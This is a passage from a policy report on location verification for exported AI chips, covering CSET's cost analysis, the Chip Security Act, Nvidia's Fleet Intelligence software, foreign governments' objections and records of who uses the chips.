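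The researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The result is strong, but it depends on the range of assumptions in the model. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only timing system would cost under $1 million, but that figure probably leaves out much of the work of following up alerts.

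CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to prescribe one. A single body should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that its serious shortcomings have had too little attention. One is that a missing reply is hard to interpret, because a chip may not respond if it has been smuggled and kept offline, is broken, or is in storage. At the fault rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3, a buyer with 35,000 chips might lose up to about 3,000 a year. A dishonest owner could report diverted chips as failures, so inspectors would need to see at least some of the failed chips.

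### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip could be exported. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). This version requires reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" within a year of the Act becoming law. The bill as introduced allowed 180 days, according to Legis1.

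The March version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and timing signals. These differ greatly in strength, and a law that accepted attestations alone would add little, because owners can already say where their chips are.

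A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control bills in the text. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

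If Congress passes the bill in December and keeps the one-year limit, tracking might not begin until December 2027. The March wording covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already running in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Seoul would apparently be exempt unless they later changed hands or moved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine that interviewed him. Nvidia's own product is better evidence that at least country-level checks are possible.

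### Nvidia's own software

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described optional software that customers could install to show which country their chips were in. Nvidia now calls it Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Three days later, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive, about smuggling.

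Fleet Intelligence combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is only about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not make clear whether older equipment has to comply.

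The new requirement could cover much of what Nvidia calls its sovereign business, which runs mainly through regional neoclouds such as Nscale and Firebird. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to a state company like Humain, and a university or national laboratory is not a neocloud. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would avoid this conflict.

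### State-linked buyers' objections

A government may accept American chips but refuse American inspectors or monitoring software in buildings used by its army or tax authority. Some national systems also have no outside connection, so a landmark server cannot reach them.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, answers that on-site audits could cover offline systems and that companies, not a government, would prove where the chips are. This solves the technical problem but again requires an inspector. A host government could have its own auditor check the serial numbers and report only whether they match, but then the state would be vouching for its own chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive idea, in which neighbouring systems confirm one another's presence. That would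 show that a group of machines was still together, but someone would still have to verify the location of at least one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a second objection, that location features would give attackers a new way into chips, including those of allied countries. Any added software with outside access carries some of this risk. The risk seems modest for a program that only signs a random number, and larger for one that also collects detailed data on how servers are running. A cautious government would want to inspect the code and control its updates.

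The fear of remote shutdown has some basis, because Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be turned off remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denies that its GPUs have kill switches, and checking a chip's location with a timing test does not require one.

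The CAIS Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill of that name explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, which leaves open whether a chipmaker could add them voluntarily or under another law. A foreign government worried about future American policy would have good reason to want a clearer ban.

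Supporters also argue that verification would let the United States approve more exports. This is plausible for the Gulf, where buyers already face reporting conditions and G42 is piloting its monitoring system for American officials. A country that can already buy freely has less to gain, and monitoring might make it more interested in other suppliers.

### Finding out who uses the chips

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, which is one of the five questions about it. For example, it would have shown that G42's first Condor Galaxy machines were in the United States, but not that their buyer was from Abu Dhabi. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. A change of tenant would not affect the timing signal used to locate the GPU.

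Learning about use would require other records, most of which private companies already keep.

| Missing information | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents the chips | Rental agreements and customer accounts | Operator or cloud company |
| How much each tenant uses | Job logs and bills | Operator |
| Who uses capacity that a tenant resells | The tenant's own customer records | Reselling tenant |
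| What the chips are doing | Project descriptions or monitoring of jobs | Tenant, and sometimes the operator |

When Microsoft rents a neocloud's machines and resells the capacity, the neocloud may know only that Microsoft is the customer. A useful reporting rule would therefore have to apply to every company in the chain.

The November 2026 rule on remote access already gives data centres a reason to record where their large customers are headquartered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. Both measures are mainly meant to keep restricted customers out, and they would not normally show how much of a data centre a Saudi or British ministry uses.

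Operators could report each quarter how much computing capacity went to domestic public bodies, domestic companies and foreign tenants, without publishing customers' names. The independent body that CSET proposes for location checks could hold the detailed records and publish the totals, though CSET has not suggested giving it this job. A state company like Humain is owned by a government and runs its own cloud, so its figures would be hard to trust unless an outside auditor had access to its logs.

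South Korea shows that some of this reporting is practical. Its government publishes the number of projects using its GPUs and the average utilisation of those GPUs, and a member of parliament obtained a breakdown of orders and deliveries. American export officials have little reason to demand this information from a ministry that is using its own chips lawfully, so the request would probably have to come from the parliament or public auditor of the ministry's own country.
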